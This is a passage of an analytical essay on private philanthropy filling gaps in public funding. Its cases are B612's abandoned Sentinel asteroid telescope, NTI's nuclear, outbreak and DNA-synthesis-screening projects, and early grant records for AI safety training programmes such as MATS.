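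Lu told the House that B612 had completed a first review of the concept in September 2012 and that prototype infrared detectors were being tested. But in July 2014 Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's asteroid programme, told an advisory group that B612 had met none of the agreement's milestones. On 13 August 2015, after six months of talks, NASA sent B612 formal notice that it was terminating the agreement.

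Lu replied that the decision "in no way changes the resolve" of the foundation, and B612 nominally continued Sentinel for nearly two more years. By June 2017 it had changed its plans, as Foust (2017) reported in *B612 Studying Smallsat Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects*. Lu now wanted to look for asteroids smaller than 140 metres, using perhaps five to ten small satellites with 15-centimetre telescopes. B612 also set up an Asteroid Institute, which began by funding two postdoctoral researchers at the University of Washington and was developing software to calculate orbits.

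The new plan suited a small charity much better. Two researchers can do useful work without a third, and a single demonstration satellite can show whether a technique works. Lu said the plan changed partly because he was confident that others would complete the 140-metre survey. He named the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, a big public observatory then under construction in Chile and since renamed the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, and NEOCam, an infrared space telescope that JPL had been proposing to NASA. NASA had at that point declined to select NEOCam for development, so B612 was relying partly on a public mission that did not yet have a budget.

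### Why donors did not pay

The theory of threshold goods predicts that fundraising for a project like Sentinel will either succeed or fall far short, and Sentinel's fell far short. A donor who gave $1 million in 2012 could expect it to achieve something only if others gave the remaining $449 million. Lu hoped to reduce this risk by raising the money in phases, each with its own milestone and target. But phases help less with a spacecraft than with a museum that can open one wing at a time, because a space telescope can't find any asteroids when only its design review is complete.

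The Allen Telescope Array in northern California shows that a project built in separate units can work with partial funding. The SETI Institute uses its radio dishes to listen for signals from other civilisations. The designers planned 350 dishes, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for the technology and the first phase of construction. Few other large donors followed, and by 2012 the array had 42 dishes, 12% of the plan. Those dishes could still observe, but 12% of the funding for Sentinel would have produced only engineering drawings.

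Allen's gift also shows the limits of an anchor donor, someone who commits a large sum early. It got the array built but did not fund its operation indefinitely. In 2011 the array shut down temporarily after the University of California, Berkeley, withdrew its support, and a public appeal raised a little over $200,000 to revive it. Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute said the following year that her colleagues had still not found a way to raise sustained funding.

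B612 never named an anchor donor. When it announced Sentinel, Lu said that he couldn't say much about the money because negotiations were under way, and that he wanted a mix of small and large donors so that as many people as possible would feel some ownership of the mission. Physics Today's *Nonprofit group proposes asteroid spotting space mission* (2012) repeats his description of this as "crowdsourcing but on a grand level". In the Florida fundraising experiment, appeals did far better when they started with most of the money in hand. B612 was in effect doing the opposite, with a target 150,000 times as large. The lack of an anchor may have put other donors off, but it is also possible that every potential anchor thought the plan unlikely to work.

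Rich donors paid for much of American astronomy before the Second World War, and Lu compared Sentinel with the Lick, Yerkes, Palomar and Keck observatories, all funded largely by philanthropy. James Lick gave a significant part of his fortune to the Lick Observatory in the nineteenth century. Alex MacDonald, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, attributes the gift to a desire for a legacy. The observatory still carries Lick's name, and thousands of people can visit it. Sentinel offered donors less of a legacy, because nobody would see it again after launch and it would work for less than a decade.

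But I doubt this matters as much as it seems, because a foundation can put a donor's name on a spacecraft as easily as on a dome.

The Schmidt Observatory System is named after former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. One of its four observatories is a space telescope.

That telescope, Lazuli, is the best evidence that private donors can pay for a large spacecraft. The Schmidts' foundation announced it in January 2026. Its mirror will be three metres across, larger than Hubble's. *Private organization plans large space telescope* (2026) puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, the same range as Sentinel. The British company SSTL is developing the spacecraft platform. Ewan Douglas leads a team building two of the three instruments (University of Arizona, *Ewan Douglas leads effort to build space telescope instruments*, 2026). In October 2026, *27 Exoplanet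 Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope* (Gough, 2026) gave the launch date as 2029.

Lazuli has not flown, and it may run late or over budget. But its funders, a couple paying for the whole telescope, avoided B612's main difficulty because they had no other donors to coordinate with. They also chose a telescope to study distant planets and exploding stars, not to protect the public. Stuart Feldman, who runs the foundation, said in Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade's End* that it was not replacing NASA and was looking for areas that public agencies "really aren't designed for". Asteroid surveys would not qualify, because a law assigns them to NASA.

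Private donors paid for early work on the Rubin Observatory, and public agencies later covered most of the cost. In 2008 the software developer Charles Simonyi's fund gave $20 million and Bill Gates gave $10 million, which let work on the mirrors start years before the federal government approved construction. The observatory had begun its ten-year survey by July 2026 (MacDonald, 2026, *A 10-year sky survey begins filming a 'cosmic movie'*, Engadget). The donors' $30 million was less than one year of Sentinel's budget, and it was enough because a government was willing to provide the rest.

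NEOCam, a rival telescope that JPL proposed to NASA in 2006 and again in 2010, may also have discouraged Sentinel's donors. Anyone who expected the government to build it eventually had a reason to keep their money. But this can't be the main explanation for Sentinel's poor fundraising in 2012 and 2013, because NASA had already turned NEOCam down twice and did not make it a finalist until September 2015. The 2005 law may have mattered more than NEOCam, since any potential donor could see from it that this was NASA's responsibility.

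These explanations cannot be cleanly separated from a simpler one, that B612 was a very small organisation. It had never built a spacecraft, and in 2013 it had two paid employees. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel admired the team but thought the problem was so large that it would need "a dedicated space agency effort", and a donor with $100 million to give might well have agreed.

### Whether Sentinel delayed the public telescope

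Sentinel failed, and it may also have done harm if NASA delayed building its own telescope because it expected a free one. This would be a case of the Samaritan's dilemma, with NASA and Congress as the recipients, and some astronomers believed it was happening. Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, said in 2015 that "the promise of something for free was impeding NASA" from making a critical investment. Timothy Swindle of the University of Arizona said Sentinel was a distraction if it could not fly.

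Sykes had an obvious interest in the matter, but NASA's own statements partly support him. When Congress pressed the agency's head, Charles Bolden, about asteroid detection in 2013, he said that B612 was not going to save the planet, "but they are doing what we need to do". In January 2015 NASA told an advisory panel that it was re-examining its "reliance on the private sector for a space-based NEO survey", which implies that it had been relying on the private sector.

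The inspector general's report of September 2014 shows that NASA had done little planning to support that reliance. NASA had found only about 10% of the objects over 140 metres. One official at headquarters, with no staff of his own, oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards worth $20.5 million, and the programme had no overall schedule or cost estimate. B612 was one of the programme's two formal partners, but no plan set out how Sentinel would contribute to the 2020 goal or what NASA would do if it failed. The auditors also criticised NASA for having too few partnerships.

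Sentinel probably did not cause most of the delay. Seven years passed between the 2005 law and the agreement with B612, and NASA rejected NEOCam twice in that time. The agreement lasted a little over three years. NASA made NEOCam a finalist within seven weeks of ending it, which seems to support Sykes, but then chose other missions. It did not commit to a cost and launch date for a space telescope until December 2022, more than seven years after the agreement ended. If Sentinel had been the main obstacle, NASA should have moved faster once it was gone.

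NASA's asteroid budget also grew while the agreement was in force, so there is no sign of ordinary crowding out. However, $40 million a year pays for ground-based surveys and would not have bought a spacecraft. Losing those three years may also have done more harm than their number suggests, because they included the months after Chelyabinsk, when Congress was unusually interested in asteroids. Without B612, Bolden would have had to tell Congress that nobody was building the telescope NASA needed. Nobody knows whether Congress would then have paid for one, but it had not done so in the previous eight years.

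B612's spokeswoman said in October 2015 that the foundation had announced Sentinel only because nobody else was solving the problem, and that if another organisation built such a telescope, "we will fully support them". That was the right attitude for a funder of last resort, but it could not undo the effect of the original announcement, because a promise to fund an entire project encourages everyone else to wait, including those who would do the job better.

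### From NEOCam to NEO Surveyor

NEOCam had been competing in NASA's Discovery programme, which selects planetary science missions and capped each at $450 million in the 2015 round. The programme was an awkward fit for a telescope whose main purpose was public safety. NASA turned NEOCam down for development but kept paying for studies, and by June 2017 it was considering a simpler version without some of the scientific goals, which led to NEO Surveyor. In a July 2026 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, lists the 2005 law as the source of the mission's requirement. For several other missions, it lists the surveys in which scientists rank their priorities every ten years.

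The telescope will work in infrared, as Sentinel would have done, but from a point between Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. NASA committed in 2022 to a development cost of $1,228.6 million and a total cost, including operations, of $1,595.1 million, with launch by June 2028. The total is more than three times what B612 had hoped to raise. Inflation and differences in design explain some of the gap, and a government project also has overheads that B612 meant to avoid. But NEOCam's team had also once expected to stay within $450 million, which suggests that Sentinel's price estimate was optimistic. Under a fixed-price contract, Ball would have had to absorb any overrun, but it might equally have refused to sign or asked for much more.

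In May 2025 the mission's leader, Amy Mainzer, told Congress that she expected to launch in late 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). GAO's audit, a little over a year later, still gives June 2028 as the launch date. It found the project within its budget and schedule but short of reserves, so managers had to bring forward $35 million from 2026 to 2025. Faults in the detector system and problems with a new test chamber had used up some of the spare time in the schedule. The team also discovered that it might need three observations of an object, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough.

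NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows engineers inspecting the spacecraft's large sunshade in a clean room at BAE Systems in October 2026. BAE bought Ball Aerospace in 2024, so the company that was to build Sentinel for donors is now building part of its publicly funded successor.

Public funding is also uncertain. In 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, and its request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the whole agency's budget by more than 20%, according to GAO. NASA's head of science still told Congress in 2025 that NEO Surveyor was well funded. In a 2023 Pew poll cited in The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025), 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon. Planetary defence nevertheless received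 less than 1% of the agency's budget in 2024.

By May 2025, five years after the deadline for finding 90% of the objects over 140 metres, astronomers had found 44%. Mainzer (*Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025) expects to reach 90% within 10 to 12 years of NEO Surveyor's deployment, or about 2038 to 2040 if it launches in June 2028. If Sentinel had launched in July 2018 and performed as B612 predicted, it would have reached 90% in early 2025. That prediction was probably too optimistic, since Mainzer's team expects to need much longer with a more expensive telescope. But even if Sentinel had taken twice as long as predicted, it would have finished in 2031.

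## The Nuclear Threat Initiative and biosecurity

Unlike B612, which tried to buy a whole spacecraft, NTI has usually paid for a smaller part of a project, either one that governments could not cover or a first version for them to copy. When announcing an early project, NTI (2002) explained that as a general rule it avoids activities that are "inherently the responsibility of government".

NTI also began with an anchor donor, which B612 never found. In 2000, a television report on how many nuclear weapons remained from the Cold War alarmed Turner, as NTI recalled after his death. He pledged $50 million a year for five years, according to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*. Nunn said NTI would sponsor pilot projects that others could repeat on a larger scale, as domain-b's *CNN's Ted Turner sets up anti-nuclear body* reported.

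### Two nuclear projects

In 2002 a poorly secured research reactor at Vinca, near Belgrade, held 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two and a half bombs. Yugoslavia would not release the uranium without help with 2.4 tons of radioactive spent fuel at the site. US agencies had no legal authority to pay for spent fuel, so they asked NTI, which committed up to $5 million. On 22 August an aircraft took the uranium to Russia.

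The State Department paid for part of the operation. The Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* puts the department's share at about $2 million, while UPI (2002) reported nearly $3 million, including $2 million from a single non-proliferation fund. The lower figure may count only the money from that fund.

Vinca is unusual because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the donor. Yugoslavia had stated its condition, and the law stopped Washington from meeting it. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told NTI that its help was critical to closing the deal. Another government might have paid eventually, but the uranium would have stayed in Belgrade until then.

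NTI's money solved only part of the problem at Vinca, and the wider problem remained. Perhaps 350 research reactors around the world used or had used such fuel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already planning the next removal, in Uzbekistan, without NTI (RFE/RL, 2002). In 2008 the European Commission agreed to put $8.63 million towards dismantling the Vinca reactor, but the project still needed another $25 million (Scoop, *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*, 2008). A US government programme later led the removal of the last spent fuel, the kind of work Washington had once needed a charity to pay for. NTI congratulated the programme on the removal.

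NTI's fuel bank was a larger project with stricter funding conditions. A country that fears losing its supply of reactor fuel may build its own enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. An international reserve of low-enriched uranium would give it less reason to build one. In September 2006, with Warren Buffett's backing, NTI pledged $50 million to the IAEA for such a reserve, on condition that governments added $100 million in money or uranium, according to NTI's *International IAEA LEU Bank*.

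Governments had two years to do so, and they missed the deadline. NucNet's *UAE pledges USD 10 million for international fuel bank initiative* reported that $115 million had been committed, including Buffett's money, and that he had given governments another year to find the remaining $35 million. Pledges from the European Union and Kuwait then met the condition. NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* lists what the IAEA finally received:

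| Donor | Received |
|---|---|
| NTI | $50 million |
| United States | $49.54 million |
| European Commission | €22.8 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, and the site |
| World Nuclear Transport Institute | €10,000 |

The IAEA's member states approved the bank in December 2010, and it opened in Kazakhstan in October 2019, thirteen years after the pledge. The IAEA expects the contributions to cover the bank's costs until 2036. They were more than enough, and the United States redirected about $10 million of its share to other nuclear projects, including cancer treatment, according to ANS's *NNSA reallocates $10 million toward peaceful uses of nuclear technology* (2022).

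NTI's offer would lapse if governments did not pay, unlike B612's promise of a telescope. The extension suggests that Buffett and NTI were reluctant to withdraw it, and a government that guessed this could have delayed paying for longer. The condition still worked, perhaps because each government's share was modest and the donor had already put up a third of the total.

### Cash for the first day of an outbreak

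NTI used similar methods in biosecurity from the start. In 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) had no ready money for international outbreaks, so it had to ask donors for money and wait for firm pledges before sending experts and supplies abroad. NTI and the WHO set up a $500,000 fund so that a team could reach an outbreak within 24 hours. According to NTI, the WHO would spend from the fund at once, and governments and humanitarian donors would refill it afterwards.

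They refilled the fund. NTI reports that it paid for teams during the SARS outbreak in Vietnam and China and an Ebola outbreak in the Republic of Congo, and for work on health threats after the 2004 tsunami.

Governments now pay for a much larger emergency fund. The WHO created its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Health Policy Watch reported that eleven governments pledged another $15.3 million to it in 2018 and that it could release up to $500,000 within 24 hours. NTI's entire original fund was $500,000. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* shows that the WHO released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies in 2025.

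The case that governments adopted the present system because of NTI's fund is weak. The WHO created its own emergency fund in 2015, thirteen years after NTI's, and an epidemic in the intervening years had killed more than 11,000 people. The WHO would have had good reason to create a fund even if NTI had never existed. NTI can fairly claim to have made the early responses faster, which is a good return on half a million dollars.

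### The Sloan Foundation's decade

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which mainly supports science and economics, entered biosecurity before NTI. It began its programme in 2000, a year before letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and spent more than $40 million over about a decade. Its grantees included a new centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University, which is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

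Sloan and NTI sponsored *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government. According to NTI, the report led the government to change its oversight of research that could be misused and to create a federal advisory board on biosecurity. Such a report costs less than almost anything else a donor might fund in this field. The sponsors can claim credit for supplying the proposal, but the anthrax letters had already made officials in Washington unusually willing to listen to one.

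The anthrax letters did far more than any foundation to increase public funding. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year. Weisbrod's theory predicts this kind of increase when voters become alarmed.

Sloan wound the programme down around 2011. Federal spending in a typical month exceeded everything Sloan had given, so the foundation could reasonably have thought that the government had taken over. But most of the federal money went to drugs, vaccines and laboratory research, often against known threats such as anthrax and smallpox. Much less went to independent groups that ask whether the government is preparing for the right disasters. Nobody gave to those groups on Sloan's scale again until Open Philanthropy entered the field several years later. It gave the Johns Hopkins centre $16 million in 2017.

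The centre survived the gap after Sloan's exit. Still, a donor's former grantees can fail to find a replacement funder even when a government is spending billions on the same problem.

### Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy made its main grant to NTI in October 2017, giving the biosecurity programme $6 million over three years. About $2.1 million was for staff time, $2.65 million for direct project costs, $750,000 for ideas that might come up later and $500,000 for overheads. The planned work included biosecurity in China, international norms for research that could be misused, and new ideas for detecting outbreaks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*. The main doubt was whether NTI could hire people fast enough to do it all.

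Open Philanthropy later gave $500,000 for work on COVID-19 in 2020, $1.25 million over two years in 2021 and $7.83 million over three years in 2023. Including an earlier grant of $476,859 for a health security index, its grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative total at least $16 million.

Open Philanthropy was very probably the largest source of unrestricted money for NTI's biosecurity work, though its exact share can't be calculated because the grant announcements give no total for the biosecurity budget. When making the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy thought NTI unlikely to get substantial general support for biosecurity from anyone else. NTI said the grant would "transform" its biosecurity mission, and the only other gift in the same announcement was $250,000 from the Gates Foundation. By this time NTI's biosecurity programme, which had once looked like an independent foundation that happened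 to accept outside gifts, depended on another funder of last resort.

The two organisations also shared people. Jaime Yassif, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the 2017 grant, later ran NTI's biosecurity programme. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and it probably helped the organisations understand each other. But it also left fewer people in a position to tell either organisation that a project was a bad idea.

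### The Global Health Security Index

Part of this money went into ranking countries by how well they had prepared for epidemics. According to NTI, Open Philanthropy's $476,859 and a grant from the Robertson Foundation, set up by the investor Julian Robertson, paid for a framework. The Gates Foundation's $250,000 helped turn it into the Global Health Security Index. NTI built the index with the Johns Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, modelling it on an earlier index of nuclear security.

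The first edition, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country from public documents, such as whether it had a plan for epidemics and whether it had tested the plan in an exercise. They grouped the answers into six categories:

- preventing the release or emergence of pathogens;
- detecting and reporting outbreaks;
- responding quickly;
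- the strength of the health system;
- compliance with international norms;
- the wider risk environment, including politics and public trust.

The overall score was a weighted average of the six. Because the researchers used only public documents, a country with a good but secret plan got no credit for it. NTI defended this by arguing that neighbours need to know what a country can do.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index found that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic, and the average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54. Within months, COVID-19 cast doubt on this ranking. More than a million Americans eventually died of the disease, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of two years and had fewer deaths than usual in that time.

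The mismatch extended beyond a few famous cases. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found that scores on this index and other measures of preparedness had no meaningful link with infection or fatality rates. Countries whose people trusted their government and one another, however, had fewer infections.

The index's defenders replied that it measures a country's tools, which leaders may fail to use. They also pointed out that the overall score for the United States concealed bad scores on access to health care and public confidence in government. The first reply is fair, but it means the index is of limited use to a donor deciding which country most needs help, because the index cannot predict whether a government will act.

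Countries with high scores on the Global Health Security Index tend to have older populations, who die of COVID-19 more often, and they test more and record deaths more thoroughly. A poor country with few tests and a young population could therefore look like a success. Ledesma and colleagues (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023) used estimates of excess deaths to correct for under-reporting, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates on average. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, though the corrections are reasonable and an independent team might also have made them. The United States remains a conspicuous exception. The result is a correlation and does not show that raising a country's score would save lives.

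Private donors still pay for this work. In 2026 NTI and its partners used Gates Foundation money to publish an African edition covering 54 countries, according to GHS Index's *About the AHS Index*. GHS Index's *Africa Making Progress on Health Security; Sustained Actions & Investment Are Essential* reports that the continent's average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. The pandemic is the obvious explanation for much of that rise, and since the scores rest on public information, some of it may come from governments publishing more.

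Governments consult the index but leave a foundation to pay for it. According to NTI, a G20 panel on pandemic financing recommended in November 2025 that countries direct money to the gaps found by transparent assessments, and it named the index as one such assessment. Foundation funding has some merit here, since governments might be reluctant to pay an outsider to grade them.

### How companies screen DNA orders

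NTI's most ambitious biosecurity project concerns synthetic DNA. Biologists can order a gene by typing its sequence into a company's website, and the company posts them the DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen would involve such an order at some stage, so the companies are in a good position to prevent it.

DNA synthesis companies that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software first compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, so a match alone proves little, and a person usually has to judge the doubtful cases. The company also asks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* sets out these checks for companies. If the answers are unsatisfactory,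 the company can refuse the order and report it.

Screening is a public good, but it costs the company money and may annoy its customers. An attacker also needs only one supplier that does not screen. If 80% of companies screen, an attacker who picks a supplier at random will be checked four times out of five, but one who knows which companies do not screen can always avoid a check. Each company that starts screening therefore protects the public less than its market share suggests, until nearly all companies screen or attackers can no longer tell which ones do not.

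Private organisations also acted before the government on DNA synthesis screening, though NTI was not among the first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and that private organisations wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. Sloan funded *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*, an influential 2007 study that Epstein co-wrote. Large DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

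NTI tried to keep DNA companies from citing cost as a reason not to screen by offering the Common Mechanism, a free program that any of them can run, anywhere in the world. The program looks for known dangerous genes, then searches large public databases to see whether each stretch of DNA most closely matches a controlled pathogen. Finally, it clears stretches that match common harmless genes, so that staff have fewer false alarms to review. NTI and its partners released it as open-source software in May 2024, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis*.

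Free software lowers the cost of screening, but it gives companies no reason to pay the remaining costs, such as staff time spent questioning customers. Somebody still has to change the law or persuade the companies one by one.

### IBBIS and its finances

NTI gave both tasks to a new organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which it launched in February 2024 as an independent foundation in Geneva. It handed IBBIS the Common Mechanism. NTI thought governments had not kept up with the technology, and it explained the decision by citing its health security index, which had found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of research that could be misused. NTI had raised the initial operating costs from philanthropic donors and expected IBBIS to expand beyond DNA within three years (NTI, 2024).

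IBBIS, which has a small staff, hosts a consortium of more than 30 organisations that decides which sequences are dangerous enough to flag. Export-control lists name whole organisms, so someone has to work out which parts of a listed virus are dangerous. The consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. Regulators are incorporating its standards into their own, and it has briefed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, a funding appeal on a site for charitable projects.

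According to the same appeal, the consortium has enough money to last until the end of 2026. IBBIS was seeking $539,800 to run it at full speed in 2027, or $162,500 to keep it going at a minimum. Members pay over $100,000 a year in fees. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, has provided core funding for IBBIS. Over the past year, most new money has come from Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder. Its July 2025 grant was $36,000, plus up to $175,000 to match what industry paid, according to Manifund's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*. Sentinel Bio made another grant in May 2026, but neither side has published the amount.

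Persuading companies is slow. They take a median of seven months from first contact to adopt the Common Mechanism, and IBBIS estimates that fewer than ten people in the world do this work full-time. The number of users grew by 25% in the third quarter of 2026, but the percentage is high partly because there were few users to begin with. One large Chinese company with customers in over 100 countries finished testing the software, and a company in Latin America built it into its ordering system.

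These results can be credited to private funding with some confidence, because no government was paying for the outreach and companies with commercial screening tools would have little reason to give them away in markets that do not require screening. The results may not provide much protection, since a few careful suppliers in China do not stop an attacker from using a careless one.

### What Washington took over

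The United States has twice come close to requiring screening. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework telling federally funded life-science researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

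NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as considerably stronger. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has tested. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

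The policy still leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies, and a future president could revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes several biologists on other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories.

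Donors may deserve only part of the credit for the political momentum behind synthesis screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes it to national security concerns in both parties, support from the DNA industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. She works at the Johns Hopkins centre that Sloan and Open Philanthropy supported, so she had no obvious reason to play down the role of philanthropy. Fear of AI also helped. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

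I think donors improved the policy but did not cause it. Without them, the White House might well have ordered some kind of screening in 2026, but officials would have had fewer tested standards to draw on and fewer outside experts to ask. Donors paid those experts because nobody else was paying them to be available for twenty years.

The government has not taken over the costs either. It has assigned NIST to set standards, keep the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers, but these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, another co-author of the 2007 Sloan study, told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money, according to Wang. Some of the IBBIS consortium's work could move into government if NIST is funded. Otherwise, federal rules will depend on a charity that was seeking a few hundred thousand dollars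 to get through the following year.

Refusing to pay so that Washington has to, as a strict follower of Buchanan might advise donors to do, seems a bad risk at this price. The sums are too small to change how Congress behaves, and if the standards lapsed, suppliers would be checking orders against an outdated list.

The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. IBBIS expects the law to introduce requirements in 2027, which would cover buyers that the American policy leaves out.

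### Public cuts and private plans

While the US government tightened DNA screening, it cut other defences. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to design against a new virus. The United States also left the WHO in January 2026. Donors cannot fill gaps of this size. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, so replacing the cancelled vaccine projects would have taken nearly half of that.

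Coefficient Giving instead works on defences that might hold against any pathogen, including new ones. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists four: protective equipment such as reusable rubber respirators, buildings that limit the spread of germs, detection systems that are not restricted to known pathogens, and medical treatments that can be developed quickly. It has also funded work on mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them.

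DNA screening is not among the four, and its main private backer is now Sentinel Bio. On the day of the new American policy, Sentinel Bio hired Tessa Alexanian, who had led the Common Mechanism at IBBIS, to run its DNA security programme. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn that AI and new ways of joining short fragments could make screening less useful, in which case Sentinel Bio would give it a lower priority. That is sensible for a funder, but it puts IBBIS in an uncomfortable position because it has few other potential funders. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody is already responsible full-time for securing benchtop machines.

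The four defences also raise the problem of scale again. A foundation can pay to design a better respirator, test it and show that a factory could make it cheaply. If each one cost $20, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving spent in total in 2025. Governments or employers would have to buy the respirators before an outbreak, when voters are least likely to notice.

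## Grant records: who has paid for AI safety

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, but it was not the largest donor at first. That August it gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million the same year.

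Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists were involved in AI safety and that Open Philanthropy saw few obvious ways to help. In 2016 it thought there was at least a 10% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But it could not tell whether measures such as stricter regulation would make that change safer or more dangerous. So it paid for academic research, policy institutes and training, and funded people who disagreed about the risks.

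AI safety funding stayed small for years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with the money they have. For 2023, it estimates AI safety grants of $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Open Philanthropy gave 57% of that total, and its real share was higher because it had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in late 2022.

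Typical grant sizes differed even more than the totals. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the LTFF. One researcher could live for several months on a median LTFF grant, but a group that wanted to hire staff usually had to ask SFF or Open Philanthropy.

### MATS, from five fellows to a hundred

ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) trains people in AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme for software engineers. Open Philanthropy gave the project $250,000 in 2019. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, according to Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter.

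The later grants are hard to trace because other organisations received the money before MATS became an organisation itself. Open Philanthropy paid $1.54 million for the third cohort to the charity AI Safety Support, and a further $2.64 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was running the programme with that charity. It also gave AI Safety Support $730,000 in November 2023 and $2.38 million in May 2024, but filed these grants under a different programme area, capacity building. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program* records the first grant to MATS under its own name, $3.38 million in June 2024.

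These entries total $10.7 million and omit at least two earlier rounds of support. Anyone who searched the database only for grants to MATS Research would find less than a third of the money.

MATS now takes around 100 fellows at a time. It accepts 4 to 7% of applicants, down from 13% in the summer of 2023, when it took about 60 out of 460. In 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three (MATS, 2026). Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, told potential donors that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted to grow further, at $40,800 for each additional fellow. Another hundred fellows would cost about $4.1 million.

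Kidd counts 446 MATS alumni. He says that 80% of those who attended before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation or team. One of these organisations is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Its chief executive says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

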